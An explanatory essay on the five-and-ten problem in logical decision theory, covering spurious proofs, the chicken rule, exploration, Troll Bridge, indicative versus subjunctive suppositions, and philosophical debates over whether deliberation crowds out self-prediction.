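The proof constructs, for any other strategy, a universe where that strategy fails. Suppose the agent first asks whether note A pays 20 and whether note B pays 5, in a universe where A pays 10 and B pays 1,000. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take B, the agent would record 5 for B. It would record either 10 or 20 for A, and so take A. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the agent doesn't take B, and the agent takes $10 instead of $1,000. A designer who doesn't know the universe in advance can't rule this out by having the agent first ask about any amount below the highest possible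 payoff.

Strictly, the trap can arise only if B can pay more than A. If the only possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10, and ties go to B, the agent's first question about B can safely be whether B pays 5, provided that its first question about A is whether A pays 10. The corollary omits this small exception, which depends on knowing the maximum payoff and on ties going to B.

The class is limited to agents that have an oracle, know their own search order, and face a known universe in which the payoff depends only on what they do. Benson-Tilsen claims only "some small evidence" that agents that know every logical consequence of their beliefs may have to limit their self-knowledge.

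Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, show that the protection depends on the agent examining itself. Their procedure goes through the outcomes from best to worst and returns the first policy that provably leads to the outcome it is checking. When the procedure evaluates its own choice, this order works like the chicken rule. They then apply it to a program that always picks Low from the options High (worth 3), Med (2) and Low (1). PA proves that this program never picks Med, so it also proves that picking Med would bring 3, and the procedure may name Med as the best option. The program has no instruction to do what PA rules out, so nothing prevents the spurious proof. The chicken rule lets an agent compare its own options correctly, but it doesn't explain in general what would happen if a program did something it doesn't do.

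Later versions dropped the explicit instruction. The originator of modal UDT, one of these versions, recalls in the discussion of *A simple approach to 5-and-10* that he and others found they didn't need it. They also replaced the oracle with provability logic, a logic of statements about what is provable. A computer can decide every question in this logic, so it can run such an agent.

### Objections to the chicken rule

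Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. This can make planning harder. An agent may want to predict on Monday what it will do on Thursday, but it can't prove this in PA if the rule governs Thursday's choice. He also leaves open whether an agent that could edit its program would keep the rule. If the agent judged each line of code by how often that line had affected an action, it would find no reason to keep the rule, and deleting it might make the agent vulnerable to spurious proofs again.

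Another objection concerns facts that are correlated with the agent's choice. Suppose an agent pictures a number just before choosing it, and at no other time. Suppose also that it is going to take the $5. A detailed description of the agent might let us prove that it will picture a 5 without first proving anything about its choice. But if it took the $10, it would picture a 10. Supposing that it takes the $10 therefore leads to a contradiction, from which anything follows, including that the $10 pays nothing. A perfect predictor's forecast can cause the same problem.

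This objection does not defeat Slepnev's agent. If PA proves that the agent will picture a 5, and that it would picture only a 10 if it took the $10, PA can prove in one more step that the agent does not take the $10. The oracle in step 1 covers every proof, including this one. The objection threatens an agent with limited time more, because that agent might miss the proof in step 1 and then use the contradiction in step 2. It also points to a deeper problem, which is that the rule forbids one kind of contradiction but gives no method for working out what an untaken action would have brought.

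In some universes this costs the agent money. Suppose the $5 note pays 5, and the $10 note pays 10 unless PA proves that the agent won't take it, in which case it pays 0. A program that simply returns 10 earns 10 here. For an agent with the chicken rule, PA can go through this derivation:

1. Suppose PA proves "if the agent takes the $10, it gets 0".
2. Unless the chicken rule applies, the agent records 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, and takes the $5.
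3. So the agent takes the $10 only if the chicken rule applies, which requires a proof that it won't take the $10. In that case the $10 pays 0.
4. The statement is therefore true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is provable.

The agent takes the $5. Within PA, the only explanation for its taking the $10 is that the chicken rule made it do so, and this universe pays nothing in that case.

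The rule is also hard to adapt for agents that reason with probabilities. The obvious counterpart is to immediately take any action that has probability zero, since an agent can't calculate an expected payoff given such an action. Benson-Tilsen warns that in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical statements, developed by Paul Christiano and colleagues, this rule may raise the action's probability only to an infinitesimal, a positive number smaller than any positive real number.

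*Threatening to do the impossible* describes a different repair, an algorithm for which any proof that the agent does not take an action is longer than the proof of what the action leads to. The agent therefore can't reach a spurious conclusion about the action by first proving that it won't take it. The post acknowledges that "spurious" is too vague to say definitively that this solves the problem, since a short proof might be spurious in some other way.

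### Exploration

An agent can also find out what happens when it takes the $10 by taking it. Exploration means taking each action occasionally and unpredictably to learn what it leads to. Demski and Garrabrant discuss the standard form, epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes each action with at least some small probability.

Suppose an agent faces the two notes every day and wrongly believes that the $10 pays nothing. It normally takes the $5, but on 1% of days it takes the $10. After 1,000 days it will have taken the $10 about ten times and received $10 each time, which should correct its belief. If it then takes the $10 on 99% of days and the $5 on the rest, exploring costs it 5 cents a day on average. Exploring works only if the agent faces similar choices many times and its hypotheses include the truth about them.

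The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. If it could prove that today is not an exploration day, it could prove that it won't take the $10 today, which would again allow spurious proofs about today's choice. Learning could also fail, because an agent that can tell exploration days from ordinary days might believe that the $10 pays 10 on exploration days and nothing on ordinary days. Its whole record would fit this belief, since it has never taken the $10 on an ordinary day. Demski and Garrabrant suggest implementing exploration with the rule that an agent that is too sure of its action takes a different one. This is close to the chicken rule, but it uses confidence instead of proof, and the agent sometimes does take the unexpected action.

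Even unpredictable exploration can mislead an agent, as their example of a security guard shows. In a world where everyone explores, an agent applies for a job guarding valuable objects. The interviewer wants someone who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it, and is an excellent judge of character or can read the agent's source code. If the agent steals only as a rare exploratory act, the interviewer may be unable to predict the theft, or may see no point in punishing a one-off. The agent then keeps the goods and records that stealing is profitable, which is accurate for unpredictable thefts but not for a policy of stealing. If the agent normally stole, the interviewer would see this and wouldn't trust it with the job.

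Copies of the agent raise a similar difficulty. A commenter on Slepnev's post suggested giving the agent a very low probability of acting at random. Slepnev replied that the copies would have to randomise in a correlated way, which is unrealistic in problems like the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Soares and Fallenstein's version of that game, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. Suppose two copies normally defect and each independently cooperates in 1% of rounds. When one cooperates, the other almost always defects, so cooperating earns 0.02 on average, against 1.02 for defecting. The agents learn to keep defecting. If their random cooperation fell in the same rounds, they would find that cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1.

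### Evaluating another agent in one's place

The agent can ask what a different program would earn in its place, instead of supposing that it takes the $5 itself. Benson-Tilsen accepts this method in his Remark 3.1 for universes where only the action affects the payoff. One way to apply it is to change the agent's program only so that it returns a preset choice in the present situation. The agent then compares the payoff of a version preset to take the $5 with that of a version preset to take the $10.

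The comparison gives 5 and 10. Each version does take the note in question, so neither statement has a false "if" part from which anything would follow. If the short program A searched for proofs about these versions, it would find none that favours the $5 and would take the $10. The method also blocks the informal five-and-ten argument. The preset version takes the $5 because somebody programmed it to, which is no evidence that the $5 is worth more.

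Using the method requires knowing where in the universe to put the preset version. Demski and Garrabrant argue that anyone who can swap one agent for another has already divided the world into the agent and everything else, "which is most of the work". A programmer who sets up a decision problem makes this division from outside, but an agent inside the world can't simply observe it.

Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, shows how self-knowledge can mislead an agent. One box holds $1,000. A second holds $1,000,000 if a predictor has predicted that the agent will take only the second box, and is otherwise empty. The agent can take the second box alone or both. In Slepnev's version, the predictor runs the agent's code, so the code appears twice in the universe, once for the prediction and once for the choice.

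If the swapping agent replaces its code with the preset versions only where it makes the choice, the prediction stays fixed. Taking both boxes then looks $1,000 better whatever the prediction was, so the agent takes both. The predictor runs the same code and gets the same answer, so the second box is empty and the agent gets $1,000. An agent with the chicken rule proves that taking only the second box brings $1,000,000 and taking both brings $1,000, because its action determines the output of both runs of its code, so it takes only the second box. The swapping agent would do the same if it replaced its code in both places, but it would first have to recognise the predictor's copy as its own code.

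Soares and Fallenstein describe how hard it can be for an agent to recognise copies of itself. A copy might be written in another programming language or otherwise obscured. An opponent might do what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, or act on an imperfect model of the agent. All of these depend on what the agent's algorithm does, but none is a clean copy to swap. An agent that searches for proofs about its own output doesn't need to be told where its copies are, because any proof of what its action leads to has to take account of them. It can still fail to identify a near copy. If two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma differ only in which action their chicken step checks first, Peano arithmetic (PA) can't prove that they will act alike. PA can't prove its own consistency, so it can't rule out the imaginary case where it proves everything, and in that case the first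 check would make one agent defect and the other cooperate.

Replacing every copy is not enough if other programs examine how the agent reached its choice. Suppose an opponent can read the agent's code and cooperates only if doing so causes the agent to cooperate. A version preset to cooperate would do so anyway, so the opponent defects against it. The agent concludes that cooperating gains it nothing and defects, although an agent that responded to the opponent might have achieved mutual cooperation. We can avoid this by assuming that other programs treat preset and deliberate choices alike, but the agent can't make that true by changing its own decision rule.

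### Not yet knowing one's own output

The remaining repair is to drop the assumption that the agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs. In standard probability theory, every logical truth has probability 1, so an agent that knows its own source code and every other input to its choice already knows what it will do. Under logical uncertainty, an agent can know the code and the laws of logic without yet knowing the output. In 2014, Benson-Tilsen hoped that a theory of such reasoning would let an agent think coherently about its program doing something other than what it ends up doing. Soares and Fallenstein also thought that such a theory might help, but said that no satisfactory one existed.

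A later theory, logical induction, assigns a price between 0 and 1 to each arithmetical sentence, as if the sentence were a stock that pays 1 if it is true. Levine explains that the prices change from day to day as a slow process of deduction proves more theorems. In his example, an agent that does not yet have a proof either way estimates whether an unfamiliar opponent will cooperate. The agent can also apply the method to a sentence about itself, such as "my program returns 10".

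Conditional probabilities help because they differ from the "if... then" of classical logic. Suppose the agent thinks it only 1% likely that it will take the $10, but has proved that it gets $10 if it does. The logical statement "if I take the $10, I get $0" is true whenever the agent doesn't take the $10, so its probability is 99%. But the probability of getting $0 given that the agent takes the $10 is zero. The 99% can mislead an agent that searches for logical statements, while an agent that uses conditional probabilities expects to get $10 from taking the note, and takes it.

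The calculation requires the agent to have a proof already of what taking the $10 pays. In a universe that is harder to analyse, the agent has to estimate the payoff, and it may wrongly expect the $10 to pay nothing. If it then always takes the $5, it never tests that estimate. Demski and Garrabrant therefore say that rejecting logical omniscience does not remove the problem. An agent can learn its own habits from experience as well as from its code, and once it is nearly certain of its choice, the same problem returns. Logical uncertainty lets the agent keep considering the $10, but the agent needs something else, such as exploration, to make its estimate accurate.

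*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) has the agent learn about itself and its surroundings together. It builds on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner that stands outside its environment, but places the agent inside the environment. The agent predicts its own behaviour as well as everything else, and starts out uncertain about both. Its actions can be evidence about the environment, including other agents, and the environment can be evidence about its actions. Its self-model is therefore empirical in much the sense required by the objection to the five-and-ten argument. But the framework also encourages the agent to infer the state of the world from its own actions, which is useful when other agents resemble it and risky when it infers that the $5 must be worth more.

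### Another explanation for taking the $5

None of these repairs requires the agent to stop believing that it maximises money. The faulty reasoner supposes that it takes the $5 and infers that the $5 must be worth more. Most of the repairs restrict that inference by supplying another explanation for taking the $5. With the chicken rule, PA can prove that the agent takes the $5 only if the rule makes it do so. An agent that explores can attribute the choice to exploration, and a preset version takes the $5 because of the preset. These explanations don't require the $5 to be worth more, just as the onlooker who saw somebody take the $5 could suppose that it was a slip.

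Many of the failures occur because the payoff depends on the reason for the act, and the repair supplies the wrong reason. The chicken rule fails in a universe where the payoff is zero whenever the rule applies. Exploration fails when an interviewer treats a rare theft differently from habitual theft, and preset choices fail when an opponent treats them differently from deliberate ones. Logical uncertainty supplies no reason, so the agent can explain taking the $5 by a mistake, an unusual preference or a fake $10 note. Whether it avoids the five-and-ten argument depends on the probabilities it gives these explanations.

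## Supposing an action and discovering that one has done it

The objector's agent learns about itself by taking the $5 and noticing that it has done so. But at step 2 of the five-and-ten argument, the agent only supposes that it takes the $5, before it has taken anything. There are two ways to suppose this, and only one of them resembles a discovery.

### Two ways to suppose an act

Suppose a friend who cares only about money has left the room with one of the two notes, and nobody saw which. We could reasonably say, "If she took the $5, the $10 note is a fake." But it would be absurd to say, "If she had taken the $5, the $10 note would have been a fake", because her choice could not have affected whether the $10 note was real.

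The reasonable sentence is an indicative conditional and the absurd one is subjunctive. In *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bonanno gives a simpler example of each. "If John received my message he will be here soon" is indicative, and "If I were to drop this vase, it would break" is subjunctive. He adds that the best way to classify conditionals is controversial, but the rough distinction is enough here.

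In an indicative supposition ("if I in fact take the $5"), the agent treats the act as something it has just learned. It keeps its other evidence and revises its beliefs in whatever way best explains the act. If it is very sure of its values and its eyesight, it will doubt the $10 note. If it is surer of the note, it will doubt its values, as the objector does, or its eyesight. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a person who knows they will take the $10, wonders what would happen if they took the $5, and thinks, "I'd have to be blind!"

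In a subjunctive supposition ("if I were to take the $5"), the agent changes the act and keeps everything the act does not affect. The notes are worth the same as before, and the agent sees and wants the same things. For this one act, it gives up only the usual connection between what it wants and what it does. It doesn't have to explain the act, because it isn't treating the act as something that happened.

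The agent holds fixed the payoffs it believes in, which may be wrong. In another of Bonanno's examples, a woman who needs hot water faces two taps with the wrong labels. If she turned on the tap marked "cold", she would get hot water. But she doesn't know this, so she acts rationally when she turns on the one marked "hot".

On the standard theory of subjunctive conditionals, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if A were true, B would be true" holds when, among the situations where A is true, B is true in those most like the actual one. The theory leaves open which situations count as most like the actual one. Bonanno illustrates this with a comic strip in which a father asks his son whether he would jump off a bridge if all his friends did. The son says he probably would, because it is more likely that the bridge is on fire than that all his level-headed friends went crazy at once.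 The father wanted him to hold the state of the bridge fixed, but the son held his friends' good sense fixed and revised his view of the bridge. Similarly, the faulty reasoner in the five-and-ten argument holds fixed the assumption that it maximises money and revises its view of the $10 note.

But an indicative supposition need not lead to the wrong choice. With the invented figures in the first section, an onlooker who sees the agent take the $5 raises the probability that the $10 note is a fake from 0.01% to about 1.6%. If the agent reasons the same way when it supposes that it takes the $5, it values the $10 note at about $9.84. To work out what it would get by taking the $10, however, it has to suppose that it takes the $10. It then expects almost exactly $10, compared with $5 when it supposes that it takes the $5, so it ranks the two actions correctly. The faulty reasoner supposes only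 that it takes the $5, and values both notes on that supposition.

Indicative suppositions cause more trouble when the agent is so certain of its choice that it cannot suppose it acts otherwise, or when supposing an act changes what the agent expects from that act.

### When the agent is certain of its choice

An agent with probabilities makes an indicative supposition by conditioning. For the $10 note the formula is:

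P(get $10 | take $10) = P(take $10 and get $10) / P(take $10)

Suppose the agent is certain that it will take the $5. Then the probability that it takes the $10 is zero, and so is the probability that it takes the $10 and gets $10. The conditional probability of getting $10 if it takes the $10 is therefore 0/0, which is undefined. Any number multiplied by zero is zero, so the agent's other probabilities are compatible with every answer, including that the $10 pays nothing. Agents that search for proofs have the same problem, because a false statement implies anything.

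The careful reasoner of the first section is sure of *Maximiser* and *Prices* and so gives up *Choice*. It has this problem with the $5 and can't calculate what taking it would have brought. This is harmless as long as it takes the $10 anyway, but an agent that is certain of taking the $5 can't discover its mistake by conditioning.

Deliberation nevertheless requires such suppositions. Stalnaker (1996) points out in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* that a deciding agent has to reason about situations it knows will never happen. This is especially difficult for game theorists because, according to Bonanno, their models normally assume that a player is never uncertain about her own choice. Such a model specifies what she does and believes, but not what would have happened if she had done something else. Bonanno therefore adds a function that specifies which situations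 she would consider possible under each supposition, even suppositions she is certain are false. This removes the 0/0 problem, but somebody has to decide what the function should contain.

One of his games shows how much depends on this. Two players choose at the same time. The first player gets 2 from option A if the other player chooses C, and nothing if the other chooses D. She gets nothing from option B against C, and 3 against D. She has decided on A because she expects C. There are two ways for her to suppose that she chooses B instead:

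- She can keep her belief that the other player chooses C. B would then bring nothing, so A is the right choice. But in the situation that she is imagining, she chooses B while expecting C, which is irrational.
- She can keep her own rationality. She must then imagine that she expects D, or at least considers it possible. If she expects D, B brings 3 and A looks like a mistake, although she has no evidence that the other player will choose D.

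Like the five-and-ten reasoner, the player who keeps her rationality fixed makes the error of changing her view of the world to make sense of an act she isn't going to perform.

Bonanno shows that a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma can coherently believe that the other player would cooperate if she cooperated and defect if she defected. Those who call this belief irrational also assume that the players choose independently, so that neither choice can influence the other. An agent therefore needs some view of what its action can affect before it can tell which beliefs to hold fixed when it supposes that action.

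### A small chance of error

An agent that is almost certain of its choice, but not completely certain, avoids dividing zero by zero, but the number it gets may still be useless. In the cosmic-ray example from *Embedded Agency*, the agent believes it would go right only if radiation had damaged its circuits, so it expects going right to lead to disaster.

Some invented figures show why. Suppose that going left pays 5 and that going right pays 10 if the agent's circuits are working. There is a one-in-a-million chance that a cosmic ray damages the circuits, and a damaged agent goes right and then wrecks itself, for a payoff of −100. An undamaged agent always goes left. The agent's expected payoff from going right is therefore (0.000001 × −100) / 0.000001 = −100. The chance of damage cancels, so the result would be the same if that chance were 1%. The payoff of 10 doesn't enter the calculation,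 because the agent gives zero probability to going right with working circuits.

The source of the error therefore matters more than its size. If the undamaged agent also went right at random one time in a thousand, to explore, the expected payoff from going right would be about 9.89. With a subjunctive supposition, the expected payoff would be about 10 even without exploration, because going right doesn't damage the circuits.

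Demski and Garrabrant conclude that the agent has gone wrong if it always goes left because of this reasoning. Going right is a sign of damage only because the undamaged agent never does it, and the undamaged agent never does it because it takes going right as a sign of damage. The person who would "have to be blind" to take the $5 makes an equally odd prediction, but they still take the $10 because the prediction is about the worse option, whereas a formal agent can make odd predictions about the better one.

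### Troll Bridge

The agent blames its hardware in the cosmic-ray example, but it blames its logic in a decision problem called Troll Bridge. There, the agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll, who blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as unsound reasoning. Crossing safely is worth 10, being on the bridge when it blows up is worth −10, and staying put is worth 0.

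In the simplest version, the agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA) and crosses only if it finds a proof that crossing brings 10. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. PA can then go through the following argument:

1. Suppose that the agent crosses.
2. Then it has found a proof in PA that crossing brings 10.
3. PA can check the agent's run and so prove that it crosses. PA therefore proves that the agent gets 10.
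4. Crossing brings 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA has proved its own consistency.
5. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that, so PA is inconsistent.
6. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.

So PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". If PA is consistent, as nearly everybody who uses it believes, the agent stays put and gets 0, although a program that crossed would get 10. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* contains much the same argument about a program that chooses between a safe action that pays 5 and another that pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't.

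This agent's refusal to cross is defensible. It acts only on proofs, and it can't prove that its own logic is consistent, so it has no proof that the bridge is safe. Its certainty that the bridge would blow up is harder to defend.

A version with probabilities makes the mistake clearer. This agent gives probability 1 to whatever PA proves. It follows a zero-probability rule, the counterpart of the chicken rule, which makes it immediately take any action to which it gives probability zero. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and stays put if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the zero-probability rule. Suppose PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". Unless the agent gives crossing probability zero, it expects −10 from crossing and stays put. So it crosses only if the zero-probability rule makes it cross, in which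 case the troll blows up the bridge. The statement is therefore true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is provable.

An agent that is 99% sure of its own soundness should expect 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.80 from crossing. This agent expects −10, because it has convinced itself that the explosion is certain and so gives no weight to the gain of 10. It would refuse to cross even if the loss from the explosion were only a millionth of a unit.

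Once an agent finds a proof, the question is settled, even if the agent has ordinary doubts about logic. Such an agent doesn't need a proof before it crosses, since it could rely on a rule of thumb that bridges are usually safe. An agent that learns could cross the bridge safely many times, collect 10 each time, and stop on the day it finds the proof.

One could also reply that the problem is unfair, because the troll punishes the agent for its reasons instead of its act, and perhaps no decision rule should have to cope with that. Such trolls are surely rare, and giving up the chicken rule to satisfy them would bring back spurious proofs, which are much more common. But someone who replies this way still accepts that the agent's prediction is wrong, and only denies that it matters much.

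A better diagnosis is that the agent has made a choice using a conditional meant for an onlooker. Somebody who knows the simpler agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should conclude that PA is inconsistent and expect an explosion. But the agent is acting as if it could keep PA consistent by staying off the bridge, even though its actions have no effect on whether PA is consistent. The counterexample post likewise argues that we should trust our intuition that the bad outcome is not a real consequence of the act.

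Chess players can make a similar mistake. Suppose a player sees a way to force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, and that she should therefore play something else. If she had played badly all day, she would have independent reason to doubt that she could finish the checkmate. But if her only evidence that she will bungle it is that she is considering the move, her argument is circular.

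A subjunctive supposition would keep the player's skill fixed while changing the move. In Troll Bridge, it would keep the consistency of PA fixed while changing whether the agent crosses. Nobody has a satisfactory general rule for making such suppositions about programs. Logic determines what a deterministic program does, so supposing that it does something else means supposing something logically impossible. Demski and Garrabrant call such suppositions counterlogicals and note that most existing accounts of counterfactual reasoning don't cover them.

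### What a surprising move says about the next one

Game theorists have argued since at least the 1980s over a question close to the chess player's. If a player makes a move that looks irrational, should the others still expect her to be rational later? Pacuit and Roy (2012), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, a set of lectures, present it with a game for two players, Ann and Bob, who can each stop the game or continue it:

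1. Ann moves first. If she stops, each player gets 2.
2. If she continues, Bob moves. If he stops, each gets 1.
3. If he continues, Ann moves again. If she stops, each gets nothing, and if she continues, each gets 3.

Backward induction, the usual way to solve such a game, starts from the last move. At her last turn Ann would continue, since 3 is more than nothing. Bob would therefore continue at his turn, since 3 is more than 1. Ann should then continue at the start, since 3 is more than 2, and each player gets 3.

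In 1995 Robert Aumann proved that common knowledge of rationality leads to this result in every finite game of this kind, provided no player is indifferent between two outcomes that matter to her choice. Something is common knowledge if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) gives the proof, which works back from the end of the game in the same way. Aumann calls a player rational if there is no point in the game at which she knows that another strategy would serve her better from there on. This includes points she knows the game will never reach.

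Stalnaker proved the apparent opposite, that common knowledge of rationality does not guarantee the backward-induction result. In his counterexample, Ann stops at once. It is common knowledge that Bob would stop if he got a turn, and that Ann would continue if she got a second one. By Aumann's definition, Bob's plan is irrational, because he knows he would get 3 by continuing and only 1 by stopping.

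Stalnaker asks instead what Bob would think if Ann did pass the turn to him. In the nearest situation where she does, Bob is no longer sure that she would continue at her last turn. If she stopped there, he would get nothing, so he can rationally take the 1. Ann knows he would do this, so she does better by stopping at once and taking 2. It is common knowledge that each player would act rationally at any turn they reached, but they get 2 each instead of 3.

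Bob has to change his mind a great deal for this to work. If he maximises his expected payoff, he should stop only if he thinks it more than two-thirds likely that Ann would turn down 3 for nothing. Before her surprising move he was certain that she wouldn't.

Aumann and Stalnaker stated contrary theorems, apparently from the same definitions. Joseph Halpern's *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* (2000) reconciles them by tracing the difference to how they read the words "if the player were to reach" a point in the game. Aumann keeps the player's knowledge about the rest of the game fixed, while Stalnaker lets the player revise it. Halpern shows that Stalnaker's version also leads to backward induction if one adds a condition: supposing that a turn has come must not lead a player to consider possible any later play he had ruled out. Bob breaks this condition when he begins to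 doubt Ann's last move.

So the mathematics doesn't settle how Bob should treat Ann's surprising move. His doubt about her looks circular. Continuing is a mistake for Ann only because Bob would respond by stopping, and he would stop only because he takes her move as a sign that she makes mistakes. He could more charitably suppose that she expected him to continue, which would make her move sensible. Pacuit and Roy report that by 2012 most theorists favoured a principle that supports this reading, namely that a player should keep believing the others are rational until something contradicts this. If Bob follows this principle, he continues and both players get 3.

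Bob can also accept that Ann slipped without expecting her to slip again. Within Aumann's framework, Balkenborg and Winter show in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction* that backward induction requires players to know that everybody will be rational at later turns, but not that everybody was rational at earlier ones. The chess player needed the same assumption. However, the survey *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* lists several papers that find common knowledge of rationality problematic or even inconsistent in games where players move in turn.

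### Before the choice and after it

The objector advised the agent to conclude from "I take the $5" that it is not a money-maximiser. While the agent is still comparing options, this conclusion is at best unnecessary. It does no harm with the two notes, because the $5 note is worth $5 whoever takes it and for whatever reason. But the cosmic-ray agent and the Troll Bridge agent follow the same advice. Each supposes an act that doesn't fit its self-model and decides that the self-model must be wrong. The cosmic-ray agent doubts its circuits, and the Troll Bridge agent doubts its logic. Each then counts the harm from being defective as harm caused by the act, and so rejects the better option.

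The agent should, however, take account of how other people would revise their beliefs about it. If Ann continues, Bob sees this, and his conclusions about her can change what he does. His reaction is an effect of her move, so she should include it when she estimates what would happen if she continued, and she can do this without sharing his doubts about her.

The objector is right about what happens after the act. Suppose that Ann meant to stop at once but finds that she has continued, and that Bob has continued as well. She now has evidence that she may be less careful than she thought, or may care about something besides her own payoff. She may even think she is more likely to slip again. But if her payoffs are what she wants, continuing still brings 3 and stopping brings nothing, so she should continue.

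## Whether an agent can take its own rationality for granted while deciding

The careful reasoner of the first section is sure that it maximises money and that $10 is more than $5, so it concludes that it won't take the $5, and it takes the $10. This seems fine, but some philosophers argue that the agent has no decision left to make, because a choice is open only while the agent doesn't know how it will choose. If they are right, step 3 of the five-and-ten argument, "I know that I am a money-maximiser", has no place in a decision, even if it is true and the agent can prove it. The commenter in the first section made a different objection, that the premise is empirical.

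### How certainty could close the options

The slogan for this view is "deliberation crowds out prediction". Isaac Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends two versions of it:

- In the weak version, an agent that is choosing must regard each of its options as something it might do. It can't be certain that it will take the $10, or that it won't take the $5.
- In the strong version, the agent should have no option-credences at all. An option-credence is the probability that a deliberating agent gives to its own choosing of an option, so the strong version rules out 50% and 99% as well as 100%.

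Levi uses "certainty" to mean a belief that excludes every alternative, which is stronger than probability 1. If somebody tosses a fair coin forever, the share of heads will approach one half with probability 1, but it remains possible that it won't. An agent could likewise give an option probability zero and still regard it as possible.

His case for the strong version relies on the weak one. Call an option admissible if the agent's decision rule does not reject it. For the two notes, the argument runs as follows:

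1. Suppose that the agent has option-credences. Then it must be certain that it will choose an admissible option. (This step rests on an argument about bets, which comes below.)
2. The $10 is the only admissible option.
3. So the agent is certain that it won't take the $5.
4. By the weak version, something that the agent is certain it won't do is not one of its options.
5. The $10 is therefore its only option, and the rule "take the most money" has nothing to reject.

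The same happens with any other payoffs, because the agent has already excluded whatever the rule would reject. Levi objects that a decision rule should sometimes reject something the agent might otherwise do, so he keeps the rule and gives up the option-credences. He doesn't call the result a contradiction, since an agent can coherently believe that it has only one option. The chicken rule is a formal counterpart of the weak version, since it prevents the agent from proving which note it will take.

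Alan Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, disputes most of these steps. Against step 4, he points out that people can often do things they are certain they won't do. A diner who is certain that she will order the red wine is still able to order the white. In the same way, the agent is still able to take the $5 note. Levi, however, means options that are open as far as the agent believes, rather than options the agent is able to take. But in that case the rule may still be useful after the agent has decided, because the agent can use it to check that the $10 was the right choice.

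Step 1 is also open to doubt, because a rational agent needn't be certain that it is rational. Hájek argues that an agent's rationality is a contingent matter, so the agent should believe that it is rational only as far as the evidence supports this, and the evidence rarely excludes all doubt. The agent might also stop being rational before it chooses. This is the empirical objection to the five-and-ten argument, applied to rationality instead of maximising money. An agent that is 99.9% sure of taking the $10 still regards taking the $5 as possible, so its rule still has an option to reject.

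Step 3 requires the agent to know both that it will choose the best option and which option that is. An agent can be certain that it will choose the best option and still need an hour to work out which one it is. Demski and colleagues likewise assume that their agents know they will follow their decision rule but not what it will recommend. One could reply that an ideally rational agent sees the answer immediately. Hájek answers that such an agent doesn't deliberate at all, because its rationality already rules out deliberation, whether or not it can predict its choice.

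An agent can safely conclude that it maximises money and so won't take the $5, provided it reaches this conclusion by comparing the notes. By then it has already used its rule to reject the $5, so it doesn't matter that the $5 is no longer an open option. Levi's argument is stronger against an agent that becomes certain of its choice in some other way, for example from its past behaviour or from a spurious proof. That agent rules out one note before comparing the two, and it may rule out the $10.

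### Betting on one's own choice

Step 1 relies on a traditional way of measuring probabilities. If you would pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, your betting rate for rain is 0.7, and on this view your probability of rain is also 0.7.

Now suppose that somebody offers the agent a ticket that pays $1 if it takes the $10 note. At a price of 90 cents, the agent has four options:

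- Take the $10 and buy the ticket, for $10 + $1 − $0.90 = $10.10.
- Take the $10 without the ticket, for $10.
- Take the $5 and buy the ticket, for $5 − $0.90 = $4.10.
- Take the $5 without the ticket, for $5.

At any price below $1, the agent does best to buy the ticket and take the $10. At exactly $1, the ticket makes no difference. The agent's betting rate is therefore 1. If its probability equals its betting rate, it is certain that it will take the $10, which is step 1.

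Wlodek Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, objects that the agent wants the ticket only as part of a package that includes taking the $10. He compares the agent to a motorist behind a slow vehicle who is willing to change lanes and accelerate, but wouldn't accelerate if he might fail to change lanes. An agent with any doubt about taking the $10 wouldn't pay the full $1 for the ticket on its own. Levi replies that the case leaves no room for this doubt, because the package is itself an option and the agent can carry out any option it chooses. An agent that could only buy the ticket and wait to see which note it took would be predicting its behaviour instead of deliberating.

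Ties cause him more trouble. Suppose both notes are worth $10, and the agent may buy a $1 ticket on either the left note or the right note, but not both. By the same reasoning, it would pay up to $1 for either ticket, so its betting rate for each note is 1. But it can take only one note, so the two probabilities can't both be 1. Levi answers that no rational agent would pay the full price for both tickets. This is true, but the agent in Rabinowicz's example can buy only one. The price seems to measure what the ticket and note together are worth to the agent, not how likely it thinks it is to take the note.

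Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that an agent has no constant betting rate for its own acts. Suppose, adapting figures from Rabinowicz's account of the argument, that a ticket costs $12 and pays $18 if the agent takes the $5 note. If the agent buys it and takes the $5, it ends up with $5 + $18 − $12 = $11, which is more than the $10 it would get without the ticket. A second ticket offers the same odds, costing $4 and paying $6, but the agent refuses it because buying it and taking the $5 would leave only $7. Someone betting small sums on rain should treat two tickets with the same odds alike. When the bet is on the agent's own act, its decision to buy depends on whether the winnings are large enough to make the act worthwhile. Spohn concludes that the agent has no probability for the act. Rabinowicz notes that the argument assumes the agent is certain to act rationally once it has bought the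 ticket, which is the kind of certainty that the weak version forbids.

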